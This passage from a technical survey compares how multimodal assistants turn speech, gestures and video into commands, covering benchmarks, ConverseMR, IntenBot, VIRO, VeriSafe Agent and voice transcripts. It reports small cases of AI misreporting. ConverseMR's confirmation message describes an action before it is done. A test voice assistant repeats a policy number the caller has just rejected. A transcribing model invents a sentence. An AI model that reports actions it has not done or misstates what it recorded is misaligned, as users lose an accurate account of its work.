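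Mistral-7B, a text-only language model, scored highest of all the models tested, with 82.9% on MIntRec and 65.2% on MIntRec2.0. SDIF, the best of the smaller systems that used all three modes, scored 72.8% and 58.6%. Mistral is much larger than SDIF, so it is fairer to compare SDIF's own scores with different modes. On MIntRec, SDIF scored 69.9% with words alone, 28.5% with audio alone and 17.8% with video alone, so adding audio and video to the words raised its score by about three points.

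The researchers also asked which modes each clip needed. They trained versions of SDIF and a similar system, MulT, with some modes replaced by zeros, and looked for the smallest set of modes that gave the right label. If no set did, they took the one that gave the right label the highest probability. Words alone were the smallest set for 70% of MIntRec clips and 58% of MIntRec2.0 clips. The smallest set included words for 91% and 94% of clips, respectively.

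Two annotators made the same kind of judgement for 444 clips from MIntRec and 1,489 from MIntRec2.0, sorting each clip by the modes it needed. They agreed 85.7% of the time, and a third annotator settled disagreements after discussion. The choices were text alone, video alone, or text with audio, video or both, with no option for audio alone. The annotators put 82% of the MIntRec clips and 81% of the MIntRec2.0 clips under text alone, and 2% and 1% under video alone.

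Part of this bias may come from the labels. The words "I am sorry" are nearly enough to predict the label "Apologize", and "put" is nearly enough to predict `MOVE_OBJECT`. If the answer had to name the cup, the words "put that on the coffee table" would not be enough. The datasets also record people talking to each other, and many of their labels describe attitudes. The results show how little tone and facial expression help predict these labels, but give only indirect evidence about pointing commands.

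### Why a correct label is weak evidence

Suppose an auditor thinks a system is equally likely to use all three modes or only the words, and the system then labels a MIntRec clip correctly. If the system behaves like SDIF, it had a 72.8% chance of being correct using all three modes and a 69.9% chance using only the words. The auditor should therefore raise her probability that it used all three modes only slightly, from 50% to 72.8 / (72.8 + 69.9), or 51%.

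A clip is more informative if its words suggest the wrong label. Mullick and colleagues give the example of "I hate you too!", which reads as criticism but is a joke if said playfully. To collect such clips, they trained three text-only models and removed every clip that at least two of them classified correctly. They then dropped labels with too few clips left, such as "Thank".

The researchers kept the MIntRec clips that text models found hard, so some drop in Mistral's score was inevitable; it fell from 82.9% to 32.4%. SDIF's drop from 72.8% to 22.2% is more informative, because SDIF had voice and video available. It scored 59.4% on a random selection of the same size, so the smaller dataset explains only part of the drop. Some of the remaining clips may be ambiguous, but SDIF had evidently not learned to get much useful information from the voice and video.

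The study also ran GPT-4o and Claude 3 with the words alone and with six video frames added, which keeps the model the same:

| Clips | Model | Words only | Words and video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIntRec, all | GPT-4o | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| MIntRec, all | Claude 3 | 57.7% | 59.1% |
| MIntRec, filtered | GPT-4o | 44.9% | 52.9% |
| MIntRec, filtered | Claude 3 | 34.3% | 29.6% |
| MIntRec2.0, filtered | GPT-4o | 26.0% | 30.5% |
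| MIntRec2.0, filtered | Claude 3 | 24.5% | 25.8% |

Once the easy clips were removed, the pictures helped GPT-4o but didn't reliably help Claude 3. The filtered MIntRec test set has only 108 clips, so GPT-4o's eight-point gain there amounts to about nine clips.

These models are old, but the newer results of Raj and colleagues support much the same conclusion. Their system scored 81.0% on MIntRec and 65.7% on MIntRec2.0 with all three modes, about the same as Mistral with the transcripts. Without the transcript it still scored 71.1% on MIntRec, although video alone gave only 16.4%. This is probably because its audio encoder comes from a speech-understanding model and so captures the words. Removing the transcript from such a system doesn't remove the language, and a good score from "audio" doesn't prove that tone of voice contributed.

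Changing one mode while keeping the others the same would give better evidence. If the user says the same words but points at the white cup, a system that uses the gesture should switch to that cup.

### TransforMerger's merged sentence

A learned system can also produce a structured command, which is more detailed than a label. *TransforMerger* (Vanc and Stepanova, 2025) turns speech and hand gestures into such a command for a robot arm. The speech recogniser keeps several candidates for each word, each with a probability. A hand sensor tracks gestures, which the system also turns into words. For example, a fist means "pick", and a pointing finger produces a list of objects, with higher probabilities for those closer to the pointing line.

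TransforMerger then puts all the words in order of time. In an example from the paper, shortened here, someone speaks a command about a cup and a cube and makes one pointing gesture:

```
0.3   place 0.80   plate 0.30
0.5   cup 0.60     cap 0.40
0.6   to 1.00
0.8   cup 0.85     cube 0.31    plate 0.24
0.9   cube 0.50    tube 0.30
```

The entry at 0.8 is the gesture, but the merged sentence doesn't show this. Vanc and Stepanova deliberately discard the information about which mode each word came from so that the system can treat all words alike. The most probable words now read "place cup to cup cube", and the system has to determine that the second "cup" repeats the first and isn't the destination.

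A small ready-made language model does that. It can't read probabilities as such, so TransforMerger blends the vectors that stand for the candidate words. The second entry becomes 0.6 times the vector for "cup" plus 0.4 times the vector for "cap". The model also gets written instructions, a description of the scene and lists of the permitted actions and objects. It writes out its reasoning and then fills in five fields:

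```
action: place, object1: cup1, object2: cube1, property: none, relationship: to
```

The robot looks up a movement for the action and adapts it to where the objects are. The combination is only partly learned, because people wrote the gesture mappings, the sorting rule and the fields, while the language model's training determines how it resolves unclear input when filling in those fields.

For comparison, Vanc and Stepanova used a simple rule called Argmax, which takes the most probable candidate for each word and fills the fields in order of appearance. They tested both methods on the same simulated commands, with similar-sounding wrong words, filler words and missing endings added as noise. Without noise, Argmax did better than TransforMerger. As the noise increased, TransforMerger with the language model Granite overtook Argmax, though its accuracy fell from about 97% without noise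 to about 40% at a noise level of 0.6. With another language model, SmolTulu, TransforMerger did worse than Argmax. Each accuracy score is an average over 20 commands, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 11 points. Shifting the gestures slightly in time lowered Argmax's accuracy but made little difference to TransforMerger's.

Tests on a real robot arm, with ten trials per task, gave a mixed result:

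- For "pick cube", Granite succeeded every time, and it could do so from the speech alone.
- "Pick the red object", with two red objects on the table, can't be resolved from speech. Argmax and Granite both did well with speech and gesture together, and Granite did equally well with the gesture alone.
- For "put cube to box", Argmax failed completely. Granite did equally well with and without the gestures.
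- For "put this to that", the language models succeeded in only two trials out of ten. With either mode alone they never succeeded.

So Granite's successes on "pick cube" and "put cube to box" don't show that it used the gestures, for the same reason that a correct intent label doesn't. The command "put this to that", which is essentially Bolt's "put that there", required both modes, and Granite usually failed on it.

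### A record that names its evidence

The Omni Demand Understanding benchmark by Chen and colleagues asks models for a fuller account. For the cup command, a good answer would look roughly like this:

```
has_demand: true
start_ms: 1200     end_ms: 2900
transcript: "put that on the coffee table"
structured_intent: "The user wants the blue cup moved to the coffee table"
required_context:
    visual: "The user is pointing at the blue cup"
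user_in_frame: true   user_gender: female   user_age_group: adult
```

A model can add items to the context list for sights, sounds, earlier conversation, the user's activity, identity or emotion, and conditions such as the weather. It should include an item only if leaving it out would harm the response. There's no field for confidence or rejected interpretations.

The benchmark sorts its commands by the modes needed to understand them: language alone, sight, sounds other than speech, or sight and sound together, as in "Which of these instruments makes that sound?" To avoid the problem with MIntRec, the designers had a language model guess the intent from the scripted words alone and rejected scenes meant to depend on context if it guessed correctly. They checked only the scripts, so a finished video may still give the answer away in some other way.

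The table shows how much of the key information in the audio-visual scenes models recovered, grouped by where that information came from. GPT-5.4 again had no sound or video.

| Model | Spoken request | Sight | Sound | Earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 83.6% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 76.0% | 54.7% | 46.5% | 62.3% |
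| GPT-5.4, transcript only | 78.9% | 20.3% | 33.6% | 58.7% |

To answer the question about the instruments, a model needs one fact from the picture and another from the sound. If such commands are like the rest, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have both facts at most 47% of the time. If its misses in the two modes were independent, it would have both 23% of the time (0.486 × 0.472). This calculation is rough, because the table counts single facts across all the scenes, and facts within a scene probably aren't independent.

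Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.4's visual facts came from hints in the text. Among 345 visual facts in English, GPT-5.4 got 32% of those that shared a fair number of words with the text it received and 11% of the others. Seed 2.0 Lite, which had the video, got 54% and 53%. This is good evidence that Seed was using the pictures across the whole set of answers, but a line in a single record about what the user is pointing at may still be a guess from the text.

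The benchmark also doesn't connect the record to an action, so it can't show whether a model's own record would be faithful. In the experiment that comes closest, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a record of the correct intent and context for 200 scenes and compared its replies with those it gave without the record. Human judges preferred the replies made with the record in 103 cases and those made without it in 17, and called the rest ties. In 40 scenes there was no request. The record for these scenes stated only that, and the instructions were to stay silent when there was no request. The model spoke anyway in 60% of these scenes without the record and in 15% with it. So the record had a strong effect, but in six of the 40 scenes the model didn't act on it even though it was correct.

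### More robust, but less open to inspection?

People often say that learned fusion makes a system more robust but stops the designer from seeing what happened. The TransforMerger experiment supports the claim about robustness, since TransforMerger and Argmax got the same noisy inputs. But Argmax is a very weak stand-in for a hand-built system, with nothing like QuickSet's types or MATCH's hand-designed edits. In Bangalore and Johnston's tests, MATCH's edits beat the learned classifiers, which did worse than even the plain grammar on a new task. Learned systems may therefore handle noisy recognisers better but not new kinds of request.

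Learned systems may also rely on words because the same information can be harder for them to use when it arrives as an image. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same puzzles about rows of shapes, once with the shapes' names and once with pictures. After 16 worked examples, the models scored 20 points lower on average with the pictures, though these puzzles are very different from household commands.

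These experiments did not compare how easily people can check hand-built and learned systems. None of them gave people records of the same failed commands from both kinds of system and counted how many mistakes they found. Judging from the designs alone, the combination rule is harder to inspect in a learned system, but the output need not be. TransforMerger's five fields are about as readable as QuickSet's merged structure, and a hand-built system that output only `MOVE_OBJECT` would be as uninformative as a learned one that did the same.

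TransforMerger could also easily keep some of the lost information by saving the separate lists of spoken and gestured words it has before merging them. An auditor could then rerun a command without the gesture and see whether the result changes. If the user said "the blue cup" and also pointed at it, the result would probably stay the same even if the system normally uses pointing. The auditor would learn more by replacing the gesture with one aimed at the white cup.

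## What changes when a language model fills in a form that people designed?

Assistants filled in forms long before large language models existed. The usual form had an intent label and blanks, called slots, for the details. *Geno* (Sarmah, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for adding such forms to existing web apps. In its main example, a user rests the mouse cursor on a calendar event and says "Move this to next Tuesday".

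To support this command, a developer creates an intent called `moveEvent`, types a few example sentences and marks which words fill which slot. Geno trains two small models on the examples, one to choose the intent and one to find the slot values. It looks for each value first in the sentence and then under the cursor. If it finds nothing in either place, it asks a question such as "What is eventName?" Here the word "this" sends it to the text under the cursor:

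```
intent: moveEvent
    eventName: "Birthday Party"
    newDate:   "next Tuesday"
```

Anyone can read this form, but it identifies the event only by its title. If the calendar has two birthday parties, the form doesn't show which one the user pointed at.

### From slots to function calls

Flat forms also struggle when one request contains another. *Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog using Hierarchical Representations* (2018) gives the example "Driving directions to the Eagles game". The assistant has to find the game before it can find the route, so the paper puts one intent inside the other:

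```
GET_DIRECTIONS
    destination: GET_EVENT (the Eagles game)
```

Such trees can contain more kinds of errors than a flat form. In *Improving Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog*, Einolghozati, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) sorted the errors into types, including a wrong intent at the top, a missing piece of the sentence and one piece split into two. They removed about a third of the errors by combining three improvements to the parser.

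Conversations posed a further problem because people refer back to earlier requests and change them. *Conversational Semantic Parsing* (2020) extended the trees to whole sessions. In *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis*, Bufe, Burkett and colleagues (2020) turned each sentence into a small program that adds to a graph of everything computed so far. One operation searches the graph for what "it" refers to, and another reruns an earlier computation with one part changed. After booking a meeting, a user could say "make it an hour later" without repeating the rest. But people had to annotate the training dialogues by hand, which took thousands of hours, according to a guess in *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022).

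Current assistants commonly use structured function calls. A developer describes each function and its parameters in text, the language model writes a function's name and the values to give it, and ordinary software runs the function. For the cup command the model might write:

```
place(object="blue_cup", destination="coffee_table")
```

This is the same kind of record as Geno's form, but the developer no longer has to collect labelled sentences for every function, and the model can use whatever context the developer supplies, such as a list of objects in the room. People still decide which functions and fields exist.

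### One command through ConverseMR

*Say It or Grab It?* (Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues, 2026) presents ConverseMR, a system for a mixed-reality headset, which displays virtual panels in the user's real surroundings. For example, a cook could tell ConverseMR to make the recipe panel follow her to the fridge and keep the timer at the counter. ConverseMR then keeps adjusting the panels as she moves.

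The user pinches twice and speaks. A speech recogniser produces a transcript, which goes to the language model GPT-5.2 together with the positions of the panels and nearby objects, the recent commands and the panels' current behaviour. The model has to return a record that follows a fixed schema. For "put the visual task on top of box three", where "visual task" is the name of a panel, the record looks like this when shortened:

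```
raw: "put the visual task on top of box three"
target: visual
app_action: apply
clarify_options: []
trigger_condition: none
user_message: "Visual Task UI placed above Box 3."
confidence: 0.9
params:
    ui_intent: adapt
    anchor_target: unchanged
    reference_label: box_3
    spatial_relation: above
```

`target` names the panel, and `ui_intent` holds an objective from a fixed list, such as keeping a panel visible or within reach. The last two fields specify where the panel should go. `trigger_condition` can limit a behaviour to certain times, such as while the user is walking. If the command is ambiguous, the model puts possible readings in `clarify_options`.

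ConverseMR applies the record if the stated confidence is above 80%. Otherwise it asks a question, and the user's answer goes through the same steps as a new command. If the request has nothing to do with arranging panels, the system tells the user and changes nothing.

An optimiser then chooses the panel's position. Each objective assigns a cost to every possible position, and the optimiser looks for the lowest total:

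*total cost of a position* = sum of *weight* × *cost* over all active objectives

Suppose a spot directly above the box has no penalty for the user's request but a penalty of 0.5 for blocking her view, while a spot slightly to one side has a penalty of 0.3 for the request and none for the view. With equal weights, the optimiser chooses the spot to the side. ConverseMR always optimises for a clear view and panels turned towards the user, whatever she asks for, so a panel can end up beside the box even though the record correctly places it above. Older commands also affect the result. Each new command multiplies their weights by 0.95, so after ten more commands an old one still has about 60% of its original weight.

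The record is faithful in the sense that the optimiser works from it and never reads the transcript. Changing `box_3` to `box_8` would change where the optimiser tries to put the panel. But this record alone isn't enough to predict the panel's exact position.

The user also hears and sees a summary, such as "Visual Task UI placed above Box 3." The language model writes it as part of the record, before the optimiser has moved anything, so it describes the interpretation and can't confirm the result. One participant complained that the system "says it is doing [the action], but it did not do it". The summary can also leave out a choice the model made. In another record from the paper, the summary has the phrase "follows you" for a panel that the parameters attach to the user's torso. A user who wanted it attached to her head would have to work out the difference from how the panel moved.

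### How often people revised their commands

Elahimanesh and colleagues first asked 19 people what they would say to such a system. The participants searched for virtual keys in boxes around a room, with different amounts of walking, and then described how they would tell three panels to behave. In 55 of their 57 answers, they placed a panel relative to the body, the room or another panel, and in 27 they asked for panels that followed the user's movement or gaze. They only imagined the results, so they couldn't find out whether they disliked them.

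In the second study, 24 people did a similar task with the working system. They completed six trials with ConverseMR, six with manual control and then six with both together. Manual control meant dragging panels by hand or choosing from a small menu.

The participants gave 988 voice commands, and 781 of these led to a definite change. The table shows what people did after each change.

| Next command | Number | Share |
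|---|---|---|
| Replaced a setting from the previous command | 253 | 32.4% |
| Adjusted the same panel further | 244 | 31.2% |
| Turned to a different panel | 216 | 27.7% |
| Repeated the same command | 68 | 8.7% |

72% of the changes were followed by another command about the same panel. Many of these revisions probably weren't corrections of a misunderstanding. For example, one participant attached a panel to their torso, found that impractical and moved it to their head. The first record may have been correct, because the participant only came to prefer the head after trying the torso. A repeated command is more likely to mean that something went wrong.

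The exact rate of replacement is uncertain. The paper's main text puts it at 32.4%, but an appendix reports that only 13.4% of 543 pairs of consecutive commands replaced a setting just made on the same panel, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. Users asked the system to restore an earlier arrangement only 15 times, so counting uses of "undo" would have missed nearly all the revisions.

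People rated the combination of voice and manual control highest on all eight usability questions, although they always used it last, when they had the most practice. They rated ConverseMR alone about as highly as manual control on seven of the eight. The exception was time spent correcting mistakes, where the median rating was 4.5 out of 7 for ConverseMR and 3 for manual control.

When both were available, 13 of the 24 participants never opened the menu, but their spoken requests for small adjustments fell from 35% of commands to 20%. Elahimanesh and colleagues explain that a point in the air has no name, unlike panels, body parts and objects. A user who says "a little further" has to look at the result and say it again. A form has the same limitation. If it had a field for the exact distance, the model would have to make up the number.

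### Choosing from nine candidates

A misplaced panel is easy to move back, but a robot sent to the wrong room wastes a trip. *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for giving commands to robots, therefore asks the user to confirm its interpretation before the robot acts.

The user wears a headset that tracks gaze and fingers, and a ring with a button. Touching the button starts the voice recording, and pressing it captures where the eyes and any extended thumbs or index fingers are pointing. For each of these directions, IntenBot then lists the objects within 14 degrees of the line of gaze or 11 degrees of the line of a finger. At two metres, 11 degrees covers everything within about 39 centimetres of the line, which would easily include both cups on the kitchen counter.

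GPT-4o gets this list with the transcript, the user's position and a description of the surroundings. It has to write nine candidate instructions, from most to least likely. For "bring me that", one of them might look like this:

```
Task: Bring the blue cup from the kitchen to the user
    object: blue cup     room: kitchen     destination: user
    intentions: voice, finger pointing
    reason: the user asked for an object while pointing at the cup
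```

The headset shows three candidates at a time. The user selects one with her gaze and the ring, or tries again if none is right. Another model turns the instruction into a plan only after she has selected a candidate. The plan is built from the robot's skills, and the robot's control software carries it out. *ReLI* (Nwankwo and Özdenizci, 2025) describes a similar safeguard, in which the system discards any multi-step plan that the user doesn't approve.

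IntenBot's `intentions` field lists the input modes behind each candidate interpretation, which TransforMerger's merged sentence did not. But the model fills in this field itself, and Liu and colleagues didn't check it by removing the gesture and running the command again. The number of candidates doesn't show how uncertain the model is, because the model must produce nine even when only one makes sense. In EMMA, each alternative in a list could have its own confidence score.

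In the first of two studies, 12 people gave 54 commands each in a virtual home with 95 objects, without seeing how the system interpreted them. Liu and colleagues then ran the commands through the model and counted 73.6% as correct, meaning that at least one of the nine candidates matched the task. Most of the errors came from the speech recogniser, which handled the accents of the participants, none of them native English speakers, poorly. The figure rose to 95.4% after the researchers corrected the transcripts by hand and excused cases where the model split one task into several.

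The higher figure probably overstates the system's accuracy. The researchers chose the gaze and finger limits that gave the best accuracy on these same commands, so new commands would be a harder test. The figure also doesn't show how often the first candidate was right, which matters if users tend to accept the top item on the list.

In the second study, 12 other people used the complete system in their native language and could retry twice. When free to mix speech, gaze and pointing, they were about as fast and accurate as with detailed spoken commands, but they used fewer words and found it less mentally demanding. Every method reached at least 90% accuracy by the second attempt. Giving the command took about five seconds, but a whole trial took more than twenty, mostly because the model took about fifteen to write the candidates. ConverseMR's median response time was 4.45 seconds.

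A virtual robot carried out the tasks in this study, and Liu and colleagues also demonstrated IntenBot on a real robot in four scenarios. The user approves a sentence but never sees the robot's plan, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the plan matched the instruction the user had confirmed.

### Records that are valid but wrong

A schema defines the shape of a record, and software can enforce that shape while the model is writing, for instance by blocking any text that would break the format. The model then can't leave out a required field or enter a value that isn't permitted. But it can still enter the wrong permitted value, such as `box_8` when the user meant `box_3`.

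One participant in the ConverseMR study asked the system to make a panel follow them while they were moving. The system made the behaviour conditional, so the panel followed them when they walked and stopped when they stood still. The record was valid and matched the participant's literal words, but they had wanted the panel to start following at once and keep doing so.

A valid record can also hide speech recognition errors. The recogniser in ConverseMR got only 49.1% of the commands fully right and 13.5% completely wrong. The language model had instructions to expect such errors and to correct misheard words using the names of the panels and objects in the room. This seems to have worked well, since the objective in the record was right for 96.0% of the commands with high stated confidence. But that figure doesn't cover the other fields, so a record could count as correct while naming the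 wrong box. Such corrections could also turn a request for something the system doesn't offer into a request for something it does, much as MATCH's restricted recogniser replaced unexpected sentences with familiar ones.

Some requests don't fit any field. Participants wanted to attach panels to objects and body parts that ConverseMR didn't support, and to save whole layouts for later. If the system supports no part of a request, it can tell the user. A partly supported request is riskier. Suppose the cook says "put the recipe above the stove, but out of the steam". The record has fields for the stove and for "above", but none for steam. The model might approximate that part with a minimum distance, or drop it. Fields that don't apply get neutral values such as `unchanged`, so the parameters could look the same as if she had never mentioned the steam.

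The transcript in `raw` would still contain her words, so an auditor could spot the omission by comparing them with the parameters. A designer could also add a field for anything the other fields don't cover, but this would help only if the model detected what it was leaving out.

### What the stated confidence is worth

Geno and ConverseMR both use a confidence threshold, but they get the confidence score in different ways. Geno uses a classifier to score the possible intents, and the highest score must reach 50%. In ConverseMR, the language model writes the score as a field in the record. In the ConverseMR paper's examples, that field comes after the message to the user and before the parameters that the optimiser will use. If the model fills in the fields in this order, it writes the score before it has produced those parameters.

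A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90% of the records marked 0.9 are correct. The ConverseMR study doesn't test whether its scores are calibrated. The median score was 0.86, so many commands were close to the threshold of 0.8, where a small change in the score can change whether the system acts or asks.

It's also unclear whether the threshold separated good interpretations from bad ones, because Elahimanesh and colleagues report accuracy only for the commands above it. The system asked for clarification on 103 commands. The model's first guess at the objective could have been right for 96% of these too, in which case only about four of the questions caught a mistake and the rest were unnecessary. It could also have been right for only half, in which case about 51 questions caught a mistake.

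The system still made some errors when its confidence was high. If the 96% held for all 885 commands that passed the check, the system acted on the wrong objective about 35 times without asking.

### Automatic checks on a program

Because a program has defined steps, software can test each of them. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, do this for the task of finding an object in a picture from a description. For "the blue cup to the left of the kettle", a simplified program would be:

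```
cups    = FIND("cup")
blue    = PROPERTY(cups, "blue")
kettles = FIND("kettle")
answer  = FIND_DIRECTION(blue, kettles, "left")
RESULT(answer)
```

In VIRO, a language model writes each program using a fixed set of operations. A validator then checks the syntax, operation names and arguments, and sends any errors back for the model to fix. At most 0.3% of VIRO's programs failed to run. For HYDRA, an earlier system, the figure was 28% to 36%, including timeouts.

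VIRO also checks the results while the program is running. `FIND` uses an object detector, which often marks something even when the object isn't there. A second model, CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, therefore compares the word "cup" with a list of common categories, one at a time. For each category *c* it computes the probability that the marked area shows a cup and not *c*, and VIRO averages these probabilities:

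*score* = average over all *c* of exp(*s*(cup)/*τ*) / (exp(*s*(cup)/*τ*) + exp(*s*(*c*)/*τ*))

Here *s* is the similarity between the picture and the word, and *τ* controls how strongly small differences count. If three comparisons give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.7, and VIRO keeps the area if the threshold is below 0.7. `FIND_DIRECTION` checks the positions geometrically. If any step leaves nothing, the program stops and reports that the object is absent.

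Park and colleagues tested this on pictures that didn't contain the described target. VIRO reported the target's absence in 50.2% of cases on a set about people and 52.9% on a set about other objects. Three earlier systems that also break a description into steps did so in between 0.1% and 7.5% of cases. A robot using VIRO would still go after the wrong thing about half the time when the requested object was missing.

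The checks on the results account for only part of the improvement in recognising absent targets. On the set about people, the detector alone recognised 22.8% of them. Breaking the description into steps raised this to 38.9%, the geometric check added 0.4 points, and the CLIP check accounted for the rest of the gain. The CLIP check also rejected some correct objects, and the share of present targets that VIRO found fell from 74.6% to 71.9%. On first-person video, which is closer to what a headset or household robot would see, VIRO found the target in only 36.2% of the frames that contained it.

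A model can also reject absent targets without a program. Park and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, to return an empty answer if the object wasn't there. With this instruction, it recognised 47.3% of absent targets on the set about people, compared with 3.1% without it, and found 91.7% of the targets that were present. The paper groups it with models trained for this kind of task, so the comparison with VIRO isn't entirely fair. But the main advantage of a program like VIRO's may be that the person checking it can see that the search failed at the kettle and not at the cup.

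### Rules for a phone agent

*VeriSafe Agent* (2025) applies checks to software that operates phone apps for the user. A common safeguard is to have another language model review each action, but before the action runs, the reviewer has to predict what it will do, and such reviews are often inaccurate. *VeriSafe Agent* instead uses logic rules derived from the user's instruction and tests a proposed action against them before the phone carries it out. If the user asks to send Joan a message that she'll be late, a rule might be:

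*press Send* is allowed only if *recipient* = Joan and *message* contains "late"

If the agent has opened a chat with John, the rule blocks the action, and the agent receives feedback on which condition failed. In the paper's tests, this feedback raised the task completion rate by 130%, while reviews by another model didn't turn any failed tasks into completed ones. The rate became 2.3 times as high as before, so it must have started below 44%.

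### Mistakes that pass every check

All these checks work only if the command has already been interpreted correctly. If the speech recogniser turned "Joan" into "John", both the rule and the agent's action would use John's name, and the message would go to him without warning.

Suppose the user pointed at the blue cup, but the language model picked the white one when it filled in the form. Here is what each check would do:

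| Check | What it compares | Why the white cup passes |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The record with the permitted fields and values | `white_cup` is a permitted value |
| Program validator | The program with the list of operations | Asking for a white cup is valid syntax |
| Tests while the program runs | The program with the picture | There is a white cup on the counter |
| Logic rule | The action with a rule from the instruction | The rule also names the white cup |

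The absence test would have caught the mistake only if no white cup had been in view. A more specific description wouldn't help either, because the program would just search more precisely for the wrong cup.

A check can catch this mistake only if it uses evidence that hasn't gone through the same interpretation. A system could compute the finger's direction separately, as MIGU does, and compare it with the object in the record. If the line fits the blue cup much better than the white one, the robot should ask before it moves. With cups only nine centimetres apart, the line might be too imprecise to distinguish them, and the user would have to check the choice herself.

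## Is the transcript on the screen what the model understood?

Many voice assistants show a transcript of the user's words on a screen. If the transcript is right, the user will probably assume that the assistant understood her. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how the transcript relates to the model that acts on the command.

In a cascade, the text on the screen is what the language model read. In a native audio model, it comes from a side branch:

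```
cascade:       sound -> recogniser -> transcript -> language model -> reply or action

|

+-> screen

native audio:  sound -> audio model -> reply or action
                 |
                 +-> recogniser -> transcript -> screen
```

Users can't tell from the interface which design they are using. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of 28 voice systems, counts a system as a cascade if only a transcript reaches the model that chooses which function to call. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode as a cascade and its Advanced Voice Mode as a single model that takes in and produces audio. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the newer GPT-Live passes complex requests on to GPT-5.5. If it passes them on as text, it is a cascade for those requests, and an auditor would want to see that text.

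Even in a cascade, the transcript is only the language model's input. ConverseMR's model could correct misheard words, so the resulting record could be right even when the text on the screen was wrong.

### The status of a Realtime transcript

OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice agents, uses native audio models, which process speech without first converting it to text. According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, this makes them faster and gives them more information about tone and inflection.

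OpenAI leaves transcription of the user's speech off by default, but developers can turn it on. A separate recogniser then processes the audio while the main model prepares its reply, and the transcript may arrive before or after that reply. According to OpenAI's API reference, *Realtime*, the transcript may differ from the model's interpretation, and developers should treat it as a "rough guide".

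The main model works from the sound, so the transcript is not faithful to what the model does. Changing a word in the transcript would not change the reply. The transcript does have an effect when a developer's own software uses it, for instance to summarize the call or start another process. The model and the software then act on separate interpretations of the same sentence, which may disagree.

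Developers can also request the probabilities the recogniser assigned to the words it wrote. A high probability for "Boston" shows that the recogniser was confident in that word, but it isn't evidence that the main model was.

### When the text is right and the assistant is wrong

OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), a guide for developers, includes logs of test calls to a mock insurance agent. In one call, the caller gave a policy number, the assistant read it back wrongly, and the caller said no and repeated it. The log contains three versions of each attempt:

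| Source | First attempt | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate recogniser | AG007-PX75 | X007-PX75 |
| Same model, asked to transcribe | X007-PX75 | X007-PX75 |
| Assistant's spoken reply | EG007-PX75 | EG007-PX75 |

After the correction, the assistant thanked the caller, repeated the wrong number and moved on to the next question. This demonstration assistant only talks, so the closest it comes to acting is saying which number it has recorded. A caller reading a transcript on the screen would have seen the right number and might have stopped listening.

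An auditor could conclude from this log that the assistant probably kept the wrong number, because both transcripts of the correction agree and the caller had just rejected the assistant's version. But the auditor couldn't tell why. The model may have misheard "X" as "EG" twice, or it may have heard the correction and still repeated the number from its previous reply.

She would need the audio to investigate further. The Realtime API lets a developer retrieve the user's audio as it was after noise reduction and speech detection, which is closer to what the model received than the original recording. She could then replay the correction to the model several times, with and without the earlier turns. If the model got the number right only when those turns were left out, the earlier reply was probably the cause.

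### When the text is wrong and the assistant is right

The same guide has examples of the reverse. The separate recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", but the model's reply said the caller had been in an auto accident. In another call, the recogniser wrote the caller's name, Minhajul Hoque, in Arabic script and got it slightly wrong, but the assistant then spelled it correctly in Latin letters.

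An auditor with only the transcripts might count both as failures. The replies show that the recogniser's mistakes did not carry over to the assistant, but they don't prove that the model identified the name correctly from the audio in that turn, because the assistant had used the name earlier in the call and could have reused it.

Agreement between two transcripts doesn't settle the matter either. Later in the call about the policy number, both transcripts had the name as "Minhajul Haque", while the assistant said "Minhajul Hoque". The caller had spelled it H-O-Q-U-E near the start. An auditor who always trusted two matching transcripts over the assistant would have been right about the policy number and wrong about the name. Other evidence from the call distinguishes the two cases, namely the caller's "no" about the policy number and his own spelling of the name.

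### Asking the same model to transcribe

The second row of the table comes from a method that OpenAI recommends to developers who find the separate recogniser unreliable. When the user stops speaking, the developer's software sends the main model an extra request to transcribe the latest turn word for word. The software marks this request so that its result stays out of the conversation. Using the same model to transcribe and respond should reduce mismatches, and the model can use earlier turns to spell a name.

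In OpenAI's examples, it also cost about 19 times as much as the separate recogniser when the request included the whole conversation, and about five times as much when the request included only the latest turn.

The transcript still comes from a new inference, so it doesn't record what the model understood in the first one. The model runs once with instructions to act as an insurance agent, producing speech, and again with instructions to transcribe, producing text. The second run can get a word right that the first misheard or ignored. With the policy number, for example, the same model wrote "X007" but said "EG007". The two runs also had different inputs, because the transcription request in that call contained only the latest turn.

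The extra run can introduce its own mistakes. At the start of one call, the separate recogniser wrote "Hello", while the main model's transcript was "Hello. How can I help you today?" The caller was supposed to be reporting an accident, so the model almost certainly made up the second sentence, even though its instructions were not to act as a conversation partner.

Those instructions also described the usual format of a policy number. OpenAI counts the model's "X077-B025", with the expected hyphen, as an advantage over the recogniser's "X077B025". This makes it easier to look up a policy, but a transcript that follows expectations gives an auditor weaker evidence of what the caller said.

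### When the sound and the text disagree

A native audio model may also be given text, such as an earlier message or a retrieved document, that contradicts what the user says. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested whether models follow the text or the speech.

Each test used a short recording of natural speech and a transcript with one detail changed. The recording might mention "three cats" and the transcript "five cats", and the model had to choose between three and five. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard. There were 57,602 such tests in eight languages. The main measure was:

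*share following the text* = answers matching the text / (answers matching the text + answers matching the sound)

| Model | Correct with sound alone | Followed the text, all languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% |
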